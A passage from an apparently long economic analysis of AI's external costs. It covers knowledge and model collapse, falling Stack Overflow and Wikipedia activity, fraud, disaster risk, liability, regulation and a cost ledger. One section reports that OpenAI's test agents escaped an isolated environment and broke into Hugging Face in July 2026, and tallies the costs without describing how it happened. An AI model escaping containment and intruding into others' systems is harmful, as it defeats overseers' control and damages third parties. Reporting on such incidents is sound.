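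Whether general knowledge can collapse completely depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. The elasticity of effort is 1/(α − 1), which is 1 in the example, so knowledge shrinks steadily as AI improves but never gets stuck at zero. If the elasticity is above 4, knowledge that falls below a critical level keeps falling because people make so little effort. Beyond a certain AI accuracy, it falls to zero from any starting level.

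Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar suggest that regulators could prevent this by deliberately making AI's advice less accurate. In their model, better ways of sharing what people learn always raise welfare, which makes them a more attractive remedy.

### Would knowledge really collapse?

Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model contains only identical people who learn for private reward. Real communities also have older experts who teach and correct mistakes because they care about their field or their reputation. Even a few of them would keep adding some public knowledge after everyone else had stopped. Robbins is right that this would keep knowledge from falling to zero, but more accurate AI would still lower it. There may also be fewer experts in a generation if beginners stop learning.

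The assumption that AI supplies no general knowledge is harder to defend. A chatbot can explain medicine as readily as it can advise on one patient, and AI systems now produce computer-checkable proofs of new theorems. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar consider two versions of this objection. In the first, more accurate AI also helps people pool what they know. With α = 2, general knowledge still eventually falls to zero unless each extra unit of accuracy multiplies this pooling by about 1.65.

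In the second version, AI creates general knowledge itself. Knowledge then never falls to zero, though more accurate personal advice still reduces it if AI's own contribution stays the same. In practice, better AI will often give more accurate advice and also contribute more general knowledge. The net effect could well be positive in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Knowledge that comes from experience, such as how patients react to a new drug, is a greater concern.

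*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out that the model's elasticity of effort was never estimated. An elasticity of 4 would be high, since a 10% cut in the reward for effort would then reduce effort by about a third. People might also spend the time AI saves them on harder problems and publish what they learn.

The case for a complete collapse is therefore weak, but the learning externality could be costly even if AI only slows the growth of knowledge.

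### When models learn from AI-written text

Another possible cost is model collapse, in which AI models trained on the output of earlier models become less accurate and less varied. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, study its effect on people who work in pairs. Each person can do their share, hand it to AI or do nothing, and both partners benefit from whatever either contributes. AI takes less effort, but the quality of its work falls as more people use it. The outcome depends on how fast it falls and on whether people would do the task without AI:

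| | Quality falls slowly | Quality falls fast |
|---|---|---|
| People would not do the task without AI | Everyone uses AI and society gains (transcribing meetings) | Some use AI, others do nothing, and society gains (personal websites) |
| People would do the task anyway | Everyone uses AI, and society gains if the saved effort is worth more than the lost quality (medical diagnosis) | Some use AI, others do the work themselves, and society always loses (journalism, fiction) |

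In one of the paper's examples, good work by both partners is worth 4.5 to each of them. Doing one's share takes effort worth 2 by hand and 1.5 with AI. Without AI, each person ends up with 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. If quality falls fast, people switch to AI until half of them use it. At that point, a user saves 0.5 in effort but loses 0.5 in quality, so nobody gains by switching. The user's partner also loses 0.5, which the user ignores. Half of all partners use AI, so the average person ends up with 2.25.

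The logic is sound, but Baumann and colleagues assume how fast quality falls rather than measuring it. Models have improved greatly since 2022 even though AI-written text has spread across the web. Developers can filter their training data, pay people for new material or keep using an older model. Model collapse therefore doesn't justify a charge on AI today, though the classification is useful for deciding where to look for damage.

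### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

The best evidence on lost public answers comes from Stack Overflow. Weekly posts there had fallen from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites to separate ChatGPT's effect from that earlier decline. Two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT. The other two covered mathematics, which ChatGPT was bad at then. Relative to these sites, posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% over the first six months and were down by about 25% at the end. The preprint, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), reported almost the same results, with an average fall of 15.6%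 and a final fall of about 25%.

These figures count questions and answers together, so Kallel and El Louadi are wrong to describe the 25% as a fall in questions. Questions alone fell by about 10% on average, and that estimate is statistically weak. The true effect on posts may be larger than 25%, because some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT anyway. The comparison ends in May 2023 because better and more widely available models soon affected the other sites too.

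Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, followed Stack Overflow until November 2025 but did not compare it with other sites. They had an AI model rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from 33% to 7% of the total, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%.

By the end of the study, the number of questions across 30 programming languages was about 80% below its earlier trend. If Python questions fell by as much, the site now gets 20 for every 100 it would have received. About 11 of those 20 are advanced, compared with 15 of the 100 before, so the number of advanced questions has fallen even though their share has risen. Only about one of the 20 is basic, compared with 33 of the 100.

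### Whether losing easy questions matters

Asking a question that has already been answered online adds little to public knowledge. Getting the answer privately from AI saves time for both the person asking and the volunteers who would have replied. Han, Kim and colleagues found that easy questions disappeared mainly from popular topics, where old answers are plentiful and AI has had the most training data. Much of the decline in questions is therefore probably beneficial.

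At least some of the lost posts were useful. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 3% of posts are duplicates, and they found no change in readers' votes on posts. If AI had replaced mostly bad posts, the average score should have risen. People who had posted before cut back more than newcomers did, and the most experienced users cut back mainly on answers.

Easy questions can also be new. When a software update breaks a common command, for example, the fix may take one line, but no earlier text contains it. The first public answer could help thousands of people and improve the next generation of AI models. Easy questions also give beginners a way to start contributing. A count of lost posts is therefore a poor measure of the cost. An analyst also needs to know how many of the posts covered new questions, how many people would have read them, and how many of those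 readers can now get the same help from AI.

Some of this knowledge may also have moved rather than disappeared. A company's programmers can share solutions in internal documents, where outsiders can't read or count them. *Coding Alone?* finds that programmers' output on GitHub, a code-sharing site, has become less closely tied to how much they take part in public discussion. Contact between different projects also declined, but by less.

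### Wikipedia's missing readers

In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, reported that people were viewing about 8% fewer pages than a year earlier, according to Pew Research Center. Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* explains that the Foundation blamed social media as well as AI, and that it had removed bots disguised as people from its figures for March to August. If similar bots had inflated the 2024 figures, the true fall was smaller.

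Henner (2026), a former chair of the Foundation's board, compares a 9% fall in page views since 2016 with 83% growth in the internet. Much of that gap opened before chatbots existed, so AI can't explain all of it.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) isolates the effect of Google's AI Overviews on visits to Wikipedia. Google began showing these AI-written summaries above the links in US search results in May 2024, but did not make them standard in Germany or France until 2025. The researchers compared about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German versions. After the launch, average monthly visits from search engines fell by 15.7% for the English articles and 10.8% for the German ones, so the ratio of English to German visits fell by 5.45%. The same comparison with French articles gives a fall of 4.82%.

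That is roughly 100 million visits a month. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's readers are in the United States, so if the whole effect came from them, their search visits fell by 12% to 14%. The study has only five months of data from before the launch, which is a short time to establish that the English and German articles were following the same trend. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google also disputes the measure of search visits.

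Lost visits to Wikipedia create an external cost if they lead fewer people to edit or donate, which the Wikimedia Foundation warns of in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. A lost visit alone is not an external cost, because Wikipedia shows no advertising and a reader who finds the answer on Google saves a click. The Foundation's draft plan for 2026–27 describes the loss of traffic as a lasting structural shift (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026). Evidence that people have edited less is much weaker. According to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, a 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues found that views fell more for articles that resembled ChatGPT's output, but found only weaker signs of a fall in editing.

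### The cost of checking

AI-written text burdens Wikipedia's editors much as AI-written bug reports burden open-source maintainers. Wiki Education's *Announcing the 2026–2027 Annual Plan* (2026) describes a real risk that students in its programmes would add unverifiable AI-written claims to Wikipedia. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект загрожує Вікіпедії* (2026), summarising a Guardian article, reports that editors must spend time checking a huge amount of AI-written text.

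Scientific reviewers, who mostly work unpaid, have the same problem. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received 21,575 papers in 2025, up from 12,343 in 2023. AI helps people write papers faster, but interest in the field was also growing rapidly, so AI doesn't account for the whole increase.

*A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) estimated that reviewers worldwide spent more than 100 million hours on peer review in 2020, and that US reviewers' time was worth over $1.5 billion. If AI led to 10% more papers and each took as long to review, US reviewers would give up another $150 million of time a year.

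Part of that time would be useful because some of the extra papers would be good. Reviewers can also use AI to find errors. The most obvious loss comes from papers that look carefully done but aren't. Clear writing used to suggest that the authors had taken care. As that signal weakens, reviewers have to check honest authors' work more closely too.

### What public knowledge is worth

Wikipedia and search engines are free to use, so economists have asked people how much money they would accept to give them up. In a 2017 survey, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers found that the median American would want $17,530 to go without search engines for a year. In related work, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the median for Wikipedia at about $150 a year.

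These answers show that free websites can be worth a lot, but they are a poor guide to the damage AI does. Respondents put a value on losing a whole service, while AI may only make it somewhat worse. They also consider losing access alone, while everyone else keeps it. Someone with a good chatbot might accept $20 to give up Wikipedia, because the chatbot already contains most of its facts. If Wikipedia stopped updating for everyone, the chatbot would get worse too, and the $20 would not include that loss.

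Experiments can show what an improvement is worth in practice. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026) describes one in which researchers improved randomly chosen Wikipedia articles about small European cities, and those cities then attracted more tourists. Some of the tourists presumably would have gone elsewhere, so other places lost part of what these cities gained. The benefit to society, that people chose better holidays, is harder to measure.

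Replacement cost is easier to calculate. English Wikipedia contains 5.2 billion words, by InternetUA's count. At 50 cents a word for research, writing and checking, rewriting it would cost $2.6 billion. But AI can now draft an article for a few cents, so most of this cost would be for checking. As with open-source software, the cost of rebuilding all of Wikipedia is very different from the cost of a small decline.

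### An example: fewer Wikipedia updates

Suppose AI discourages some volunteers, so English Wikipedia gets 5% fewer updates. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan put Wikipedia's total at more than 130 billion page views a year. If half of these are in English, English Wikipedia gets more than 65 billion.

In a mild case, one extra view in 10,000 lacks a fact that the reader needs, and the reader spends two minutes finding it elsewhere. If readers' time is worth $10 an hour, the yearly cost is about $2 million. In a severe case, one extra view in 1,000 lacks a needed fact, finding it takes ten minutes, and readers' time is worth $30 an hour, which brings the yearly cost to $325 million.

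The alternative is to pay people to make the missing updates. If volunteers normally rewrite 4% of the encyclopedia's words each year and 5% of that work is lost, about 10 million words a year are left to write. This would cost $1 million at 10 cents a word and $10 million at $1 a word. Separately, if editors spend half an hour checking each of 1,000 suspicious AI-written passages a day, their time costs $4.6 million a year at $25 an hour.

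| Yearly cost | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' lost time, if nobody makes the updates | $2 million | $325 million |
| Or paid writers make the updates | $1 million | $10 million |
| Editors' time checking AI-written text | $4.6 million | $4.6 million |

An analyst should count either the readers' lost time or the cost of paid writers, but not both, because the writers would prevent the readers' loss. With the cost of checking added, the total is about $6 million to $15 million if someone pays for the updates and $7 million to $330 million if nobody does. In the severe case, spending $10 million on writers would save readers $325 million, which means that much of the cost would come from the failure to organise a cheaper remedy.

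The range reflects uncertainty about how many updates AI has prevented and how often readers miss them, so its midpoint can't be used as a price. An estimate of $150 million is no better supported than one of $15 million. A price would also have to equal the external cost of one more AI answer, which could be nothing for a well-known fact and several dollars for the solution to a new problem that thousands of people are about to have. The most useful evidence would come from tracking how often people edit articles that lose readers to AI and how quickly errors in those articles get fixed.

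## Accidents, misuse and rare disasters

AI can also do harm when criminals misuse it, or when a system does something its developer did not intend. Fraud and computer intrusions happen often enough for analysts to count them, so the main difficulty is working out what they cost and how much of that cost AI caused. A disaster that kills a million people may never happen, and the main difficulty in valuing that risk is estimating its probability.

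### Counting fraud and intrusions

Victims of an attack pay for investigation and repairs on top of what the attackers take, and people who aren't attacked spend money on precautions. Suppose criminals imitate executives' voices to trick companies into sending money. AI increases the number of companies they rob each year from 200 to 300, and the amount they take from each from $50,000 to $60,000. Every victim also spends $20,000 on clean-up. Another 100,000 companies that aren't robbed each raise their yearly spending on payment checks from $100 to $300.

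| Yearly cost | Without AI | With AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money stolen | $10 million | $18 million | $8 million |
| Clean-up by victims | $4 million | $6 million | $2 million |
| Precautions by other companies | $10 million | $30 million | $20 million |
| Total | $24 million | $54 million | $30 million |

A crime report that included every fraud involving AI would show a loss of $18 million. Criminals would have stolen $10 million of that without AI, and the total omits the $22 million that AI added in clean-up and precaution costs.

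The stolen money belongs on a separate line because theft is a transfer. Analysts usually still count it as a cost because they give no weight to the thief's gain. If they counted the gain, AI's contribution would be $22 million plus whatever the criminals spent carrying out the extra frauds.

Reported losses can be too low or too high. Some companies hide intrusions to avoid embarrassment, and others never notice they were attacked. Victims who hope for compensation have a reason to exaggerate. Surveys avoid some of these problems, but a few large losses can dominate the estimate. If 1,000 respondents represent 100 million adults, one person who lost $50,000 adds $5 billion to the national total.

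A rise in losses is also weak evidence of harm from AI. People reported losses of $6.9 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2021, $10.3 billion in 2022 and $16.6 billion in 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so chatbots cannot explain the first increase, which was about 50%.

A better method is to compare frauds that AI makes much easier, such as fake voices, with frauds it hardly affects, such as forged cheques, in the same places and months. This comparison will still overstate AI's effect if criminals switch from forging cheques to faking voices. An estimate of the net effect should also subtract the attacks that AI prevents, for example by finding flaws in open-source software before criminals do.

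### Who paid for the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The baseline is simple in this case because the break-in would not have happened without the test.

OpenAI used AI to search more than 7 billion log entries for evidence of what its agents had done. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) estimates the computing cost at $4 million to $15 million, depending on the chips, and describes $7 million as a safe bet. This cost of the accident is not external, because OpenAI paid it.

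The external costs are what Hugging Face spent on investigation and repairs, less any compensation, plus the value of the time its customers spent checking whether the intruders had reached their data. OpenAI, one of those customers, asked Hugging Face about its own data on 17 July, before it knew that its agents were responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). If 20,000 other customers each spent two hours checking, and their time was worth $75 an hour, the total for those customers would be $3 million.

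Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power so that the site's users could build cyber defences, as The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports. The request was for future work, so economists should not count the $100 million as damage done. OpenAI helped with the forensic investigation but had not publicly agreed to the request when eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* appeared, before OpenAI's technical report in August.

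California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. He wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers dangerous, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If Bonta wins, the payment will depend on what OpenAI earned rather than what other people lost, so it will not measure the external cost.

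### A small chance of a million deaths

Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an AI disaster that kills one million people. That is 100 expected deaths a year, which cost $1 billion at a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million. The expected cost rises to $100 billion if the chance is 1 in 100 and falls to $10 million if it is 1 in a million.

Experience cannot show which of these is right. Ten years without a disaster are 99.9% likely if the yearly chance of one is 1 in 10,000, and still 90% likely if it is 1 in 100. It would take about 30,000 years without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance is below 1 in 10,000.

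Analysts can instead break the disaster into steps. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that someone attempts an attack in a given year, a 1 in 10 chance that AI gives them the help they need, a 1 in 10 chance that safeguards fail, and a 1 in 10 chance that the attack then succeeds. Together these give a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster each year, so if the disaster would cause $10 trillion in damage, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. But if each of the four guesses could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the expected loss could be anywhere from $12 million to $81 billion a year. This method is more useful for finding the step where a safeguard would help most than for estimating the total.

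The baseline matters for disasters too. If, even without AI, the same event would have a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening, AI adds only half of the $1 billion.

The VSL is also less reliable for catastrophes because it treats each death as a separate event. In a country of 340 million people, the disaster in the example adds about 3 in 10 million to each person's yearly risk of death. The VSL can be applied to a risk that small, and it gives a value of about $3 a person. But a million deaths at once could also overwhelm hospitals and bankrupt employers, so the true cost could be well above $10 trillion.

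Multiplying the risk of death by the value of a statistical life (VSL) stops working when each person's risk is large. At $10 million per life, a 1% risk of death implies that people would pay $100,000 to avoid it, which is more than the yearly US GDP per head of about $85,000. A 50% risk implies $5 million, which few people have. The amount people could pay to avoid such a risk depends mostly on their wealth. The VSL also does not include the value of the future generations that extinction would prevent.

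### How much to spend on preventing extinction

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of GDP people should give up to make human extinction less likely, if they care only about their own lives. In his model, spending a share s of GDP every year for T years lowers the risk from δ₀ to

δ = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ(1 − ξ)^(sT)]

Here φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that would disappear if society spent one year's GDP. In the baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, φ and ξ are both one half, and a life is worth $10 million. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

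| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger comes in 20 years, not 10 | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with initial risks of up to 2%. The best share to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in another third, mostly where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

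These shares look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 a year for ten years costs each person about $134,000, but it lowers their risk of death by only a third of a percentage point, worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The formula appears to include the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one year of lost consumption. If it included all ten years of cost, the baseline would justify no spending. Spending would be worthwhile only if the initial risk exceeded about 2.4%, and at 5% the best share would be about 8% of GDP.

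The answer therefore depends even more on the probability than Jones's table suggests. He cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, doubts that such surveys are reliable, because people misjudge small probabilities and their answers depend on how a question is framed (Lashkari, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*).

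Lashkari also questions Jones's comparison with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The deaths from Covid and the cost of preventing them were plain to see, but it is much less clear what spending on AI safety would buy. Many proposals for reducing the risk would also slow AI development, so their cost includes lost benefits as well as money. Lashkari also asks whether extinction is the same as the death of every individual, and whether people should be especially cautious when nobody knows the odds. Both points could justify spending more than Jones's formula suggests.

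A modest programme costing 0.1% of US GDP, or about $29 billion a year, would come to $850 per person over ten years. At $10 million per life, this would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 1% to 0.99%. Jones's baseline assumes that it would achieve less than half that reduction, but the first measures a government paid for might well be much more effective than the average. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even without counting future generations.

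### Why liability law is not enough

Developers would have good reason to prevent harm if they had to pay for all of it, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a developer worth $50 billion caused a million deaths and owed $10 million for each, it could pay only 0.5% of the $10 trillion. If this disaster had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the developer's expected payment would be $5 million a year, while the expected harm would be $1 billion. A safeguard that cost $20 million a year and halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $500 million a year but the developer's expected payment by only $2.5 million.

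Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that insurance would not close this gap, because a disaster on that scale would exceed the coverage of any plausible policy. LawAI, a legal research institute, suggests that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. If there were 20 such accidents a year, adding $50 million to each award would make developers pay for the full $1 billion of expected harm. LawAI acknowledges that this would fail for disasters that come without warning, and that developers might move to countries with weaker laws.

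Harm from AI can also be hard to trace. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find evidence against its own agents until 20 July, even with full access to its own records. A fraud victim cannot see the criminal's chatbot history and may never learn which company's model was used. If victims can prove only one case in five, developers expect to pay for only a fifth of the harm, unless courts multiply the awards.

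Some insurers are also withdrawing cover. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes injuries and property damage arising from generative AI from a company's general liability policy (Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). More insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions, although a Verisk vice president did not know how many had adopted them (Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026)). Cyber insurance and other policies may still cover some losses from AI (Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026)).

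Losing insurance could make a rich company more careful, since it would have to pay for accidents itself. For a small company with few assets, it mostly means that victims go unpaid. It also leaves no insurer with a reason to inspect the company's safeguards or charge it more for taking risks.

### Taxing harm or testing first

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) compare taxes with mandatory testing when nobody knows how harmful a product will be. Suppose a million people would each pay $100 for an AI product. There is a 90% chance that it is harmless and a 10% chance that each user causes $1,500 of harm to others. The expected harm of $150 per user exceeds the $100 each would pay, so releasing the product to everyone immediately would be a mistake.

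A government could tax the harm that actually occurs or the harm it expects. The table assumes the developer suffers none of the harm. "Limited liability" means the tax cannot exceed the developer's revenue.

| Policy | Tax the developer expects, per user | Releases to everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | $0 | Yes |
| Tax on actual harm | $150 | No |
| Tax on actual harm, but the developer thinks the risk is 5% | $75 | Yes |
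| Tax on actual harm, with limited liability | $10 | Yes |
| Tax on expected harm, with limited liability | $100 | No |

A tax on actual harm works if the developer can pay it and agrees with the regulator about the risk. A developer that is more optimistic than the regulator expects to pay less tax and releases the product anyway. With limited liability, even a developer that accepts the regulator's estimate releases it, because it can lose at most its revenue.

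A tax on expected harm performs better in this example because the developer pays it whether or not the harm occurs. In 2024, Guerreiro and colleagues concluded that limited liability does not undermine such a tax. In the 2026 version of their paper, they find that the tax still leads to the right decision on final release but makes tests too large. Each tester causes $150 of expected harm and gains $100, so each extra tester costs society $50. The developer earns nothing from the test after tax, whatever its size, but prefers a bigger test because it is more likely to produce useful information.

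Disagreement about risk also makes a tax on expected harm hard to set. The right tax depends partly on what the developer believes, because an optimistic developer needs a stronger incentive to hold back. The regulator cannot observe those beliefs, and developers can lower their tax by pretending to be pessimistic.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend regulating in two stages. The regulator first decides whether to allow full release or only a test with a limited number of users. After the test, it approves the product or orders its withdrawal. If a test on 10,000 people would reveal whether the product in the example is harmful, the test would cost society $500,000 on average and give a 90% chance of safely releasing a product worth $100 million. The regulator needs its own estimate of the harm but does not need to know what the developer believes.

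Developers sometimes run limited releases voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

The case for testing is strong when harms are common and a company can withdraw its product. It is weaker for rare disasters, because a small test will almost never reveal a danger that appears once in 10,000 years. If a developer has already published a model for anyone to download, it also can't withdraw the model after a test finds a problem. Tests can harm outsiders too, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

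Guerreiro and colleagues also judge every policy in their model by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator exaggerates the danger, it will block useful products, and this will count as a success in the model. They accept that taxing actual harm works well when developers know much more than regulators and largely agree with them about the risk.

### Whether the problem is ignorance

A disaster that killed everyone would kill the developers too. Some people therefore argue that the main danger is developers' ignorance of the risk rather than an external cost, since no sensible developer would knowingly build something likely to kill its own staff.

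Developers bear only a tiny share of the harm from an AI catastrophe. Suppose a company with 5,000 employees considers a project with a 1% chance of causing human extinction. The expected toll is 50 deaths among its staff and about 80 million worldwide. At $10 million per life, the expected loss among its staff is $500 million. A company that counted only its own people's lives would go ahead if it expected a profit of more than that. If it also believed a rival would build the same system anyway, it would see even less reason to stop.

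Ignorance is still a large part of the problem, and it calls for a different remedy than external costs do. To separate the two, an analyst can ask what a developer would do if it knew the danger. In the $100 product example, a developer that knew each user would cause $1,500 of harm to others would still profit from selling the product, so information alone would not stop the sale. If the developer's own expected losses would outweigh its profit once it understood the danger, research and testing could be enough to change its decision. A tax based on a guess about the same danger would not give the developer any new information.

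## Adding up the costs and setting them against the benefits

A ledger of AI's external costs has one row per cost, showing how much it comes to, who bears it and how firm the evidence is. This one covers the United States in 2025, in 2025 dollars:

| Cost | Quantity | Best guess | Range | Who bears it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon from grid power | 50 TWh | $4.0 billion | $3.0–5.0 billion | People worldwide, mostly in the future | Good on tonnes, disputed on price |
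| Air pollution from grid power | 50 TWh | $1.5 billion | $0.7–2.6 billion | People downwind, often in other states | Fairly good |
| Layoffs | 55,000 jobs | $3.5 billion | $1.8–7.0 billion | Workers and taxpayers | Weak on the number of jobs |
| Living near a data centre | $20.6 billion fall in home values | $0.4 billion | $0.2–0.8 billion | Neighbours | Fair for large sites |
| On-site turbines and generators | Unknown | Blank | | People downwind | Good for one site |
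| Unpaid grid costs, lower reliability | Unknown | Blank | | Other electricity customers | Weak |
| Water | Unknown | Blank | | Other local users | Good for a few sites |
| Open-source software, public knowledge | Unknown | Blank | | Users and volunteers | Weak on value |
| Fraud and intrusions | Unknown | Blank | | Victims and those who take precautions | Weak on AI's share |
| Rare disasters | Unknown | Blank | | Potentially everyone | Very weak |
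| **Priced rows** | | **$9.4 billion** | **$7–13.5 billion** | | |

The 50 terawatt-hours (TWh) are about a fifth of Muller's total for all data centres, midway between the 15% and 25% shares that others attribute to AI. The air pollution estimate uses $30 per megawatt-hour, midway between his figure and the one the MIT study implies. The best guess for layoffs uses the lower cost per job, $64,000, and the low end of the layoffs range assumes that AI caused only half the cuts employers blamed on it. The housing row spreads the fall in home values over many years and assigns half of it to AI, though that share is little more than a guess.

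Each row should cover the harm caused by one year's activity, even if the harm comes later. A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2025 does damage for centuries, and a worker laid off that year may earn less until 2045. Both losses belong in the 2025 ledger at their present value. The Southaven turbines started up in 2026, so their harm belongs in the 2026 ledger. The estimate for the deaths they cause is $49 million in 2019 dollars, which would enter as roughly $61 million because US prices rose by about a quarter between 2019 and 2025.

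Transfers go on a separate list. The largest is the $9.3 billion that data centres of all kinds added to PJM's capacity charges for the year starting in June 2025. Counting it as a cost would double the total, even though most of the money went to the owners of existing power plants.

Adding up every high figure gives $15.4 billion, but all the rows are unlikely to be at their worst together. If the errors are independent, an analyst can square each row's distance from its best guess, add the squares and take the square root. The two electricity rows are not independent, because both are too low if AI used more power than assumed. Their distances therefore need adding first, which gives $2.1 billion on the high side. The whole upper margin is then

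√(2.1² + 3.5² + 0.4²) = $4.1 billion

Much of the disagreement about the social cost of carbon (SCC) is ethical, so the ledger should show a total for each SCC value. At $50 a tonne instead of $190, the priced rows total $6.5 billion.

The blank rows have to stay in the table, because a reader who sees only $9.4 billion will assume the other costs are zero. Some of these rows can be filled with a conditional figure. For disasters, the table could show $1 billion for every 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a million deaths.

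### What users would accept to give AI up

Most people pay nothing for the chatbots they use, so sales are a poor measure of what the chatbots are worth. Sales leave out consumer surplus, which is a product's value to its users beyond what they pay. To estimate it, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked US adults who use AI whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, picked at random from seven between $1 and $500. The shares who refused at each sum form a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value.

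| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* raises the total to $183 billion for July 2026. All of the growth since March came from new users, and the average value per user fell slightly.

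The mean is the right figure for calculating total benefits, but the gap between it and the median shows how much of that total depends on a minority of users. If everyone had valued AI in 2025 only as much as the median user did, the total would have been $4 billion, less than half the priced costs.

The estimate also depends heavily on the $500 cap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the cap conservative because 12% of respondents refused $500. But their fitted curve falls so slowly that the average rises without limit as the cap is raised. The mean and median they report imply that a $200 cap would have given about $90 billion for 2026, and a $1,000 cap about $280 billion. The offers were also hypothetical, and some people who refused $500 might have accepted it if the money were real. The $172 billion estimate is good evidence that AI is worth far more to its users than they pay for it,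 but the figure is imprecise.

### What AI adds to output

The other common measure of benefit is gross domestic product (GDP). *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is small because about three-quarters of the extra investment went on imports.

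Both figures measure how much extra work and equipment the economy used in building data centres, not the benefits of AI. They would be the same if nobody ever switched the servers on. Some of that work would otherwise have gone to other projects. Spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13% in a year, after adjusting for construction costs.

The benefit to look for is higher productivity, meaning more output from the same work and equipment. So far the evidence is thin:

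- In July 2026, Furman thought AI might have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, as 冯 (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*. In the same article, Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, accepts that AI has raised productivity in some fields but denies that it explains the national growth of 2024 and 2025. By November, Furman was calling the signs "debatable and not large".
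- Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, judge that the recent rise in productivity growth mostly predates generative AI. They still expect large effects eventually.
- Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, reads the revised national data of March 2026 as a first sign of gains.

Forecasts differ just as much. Daron Acemoglu calculates the possible gain by multiplying the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI can do by how much AI cuts their cost. If those tasks make up 5% of GDP and AI cuts their cost by 14%, the economy gains 0.7%. His estimate is below 0.66% over ten years, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*. It will be too low if AI takes on many more tasks than he assumed, which seems likely given how quickly the models are improving.

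Even a well-measured rise in GDP can differ from the change in welfare, and unpriced pollution is only one reason. If a family replaces a $1,000 tutor with an equally good free chatbot and spends the money on a holiday, GDP includes the holiday but not the tutoring the family still gets. GDP also counts a dollar of output the same whether or not people worked longer hours to produce it.

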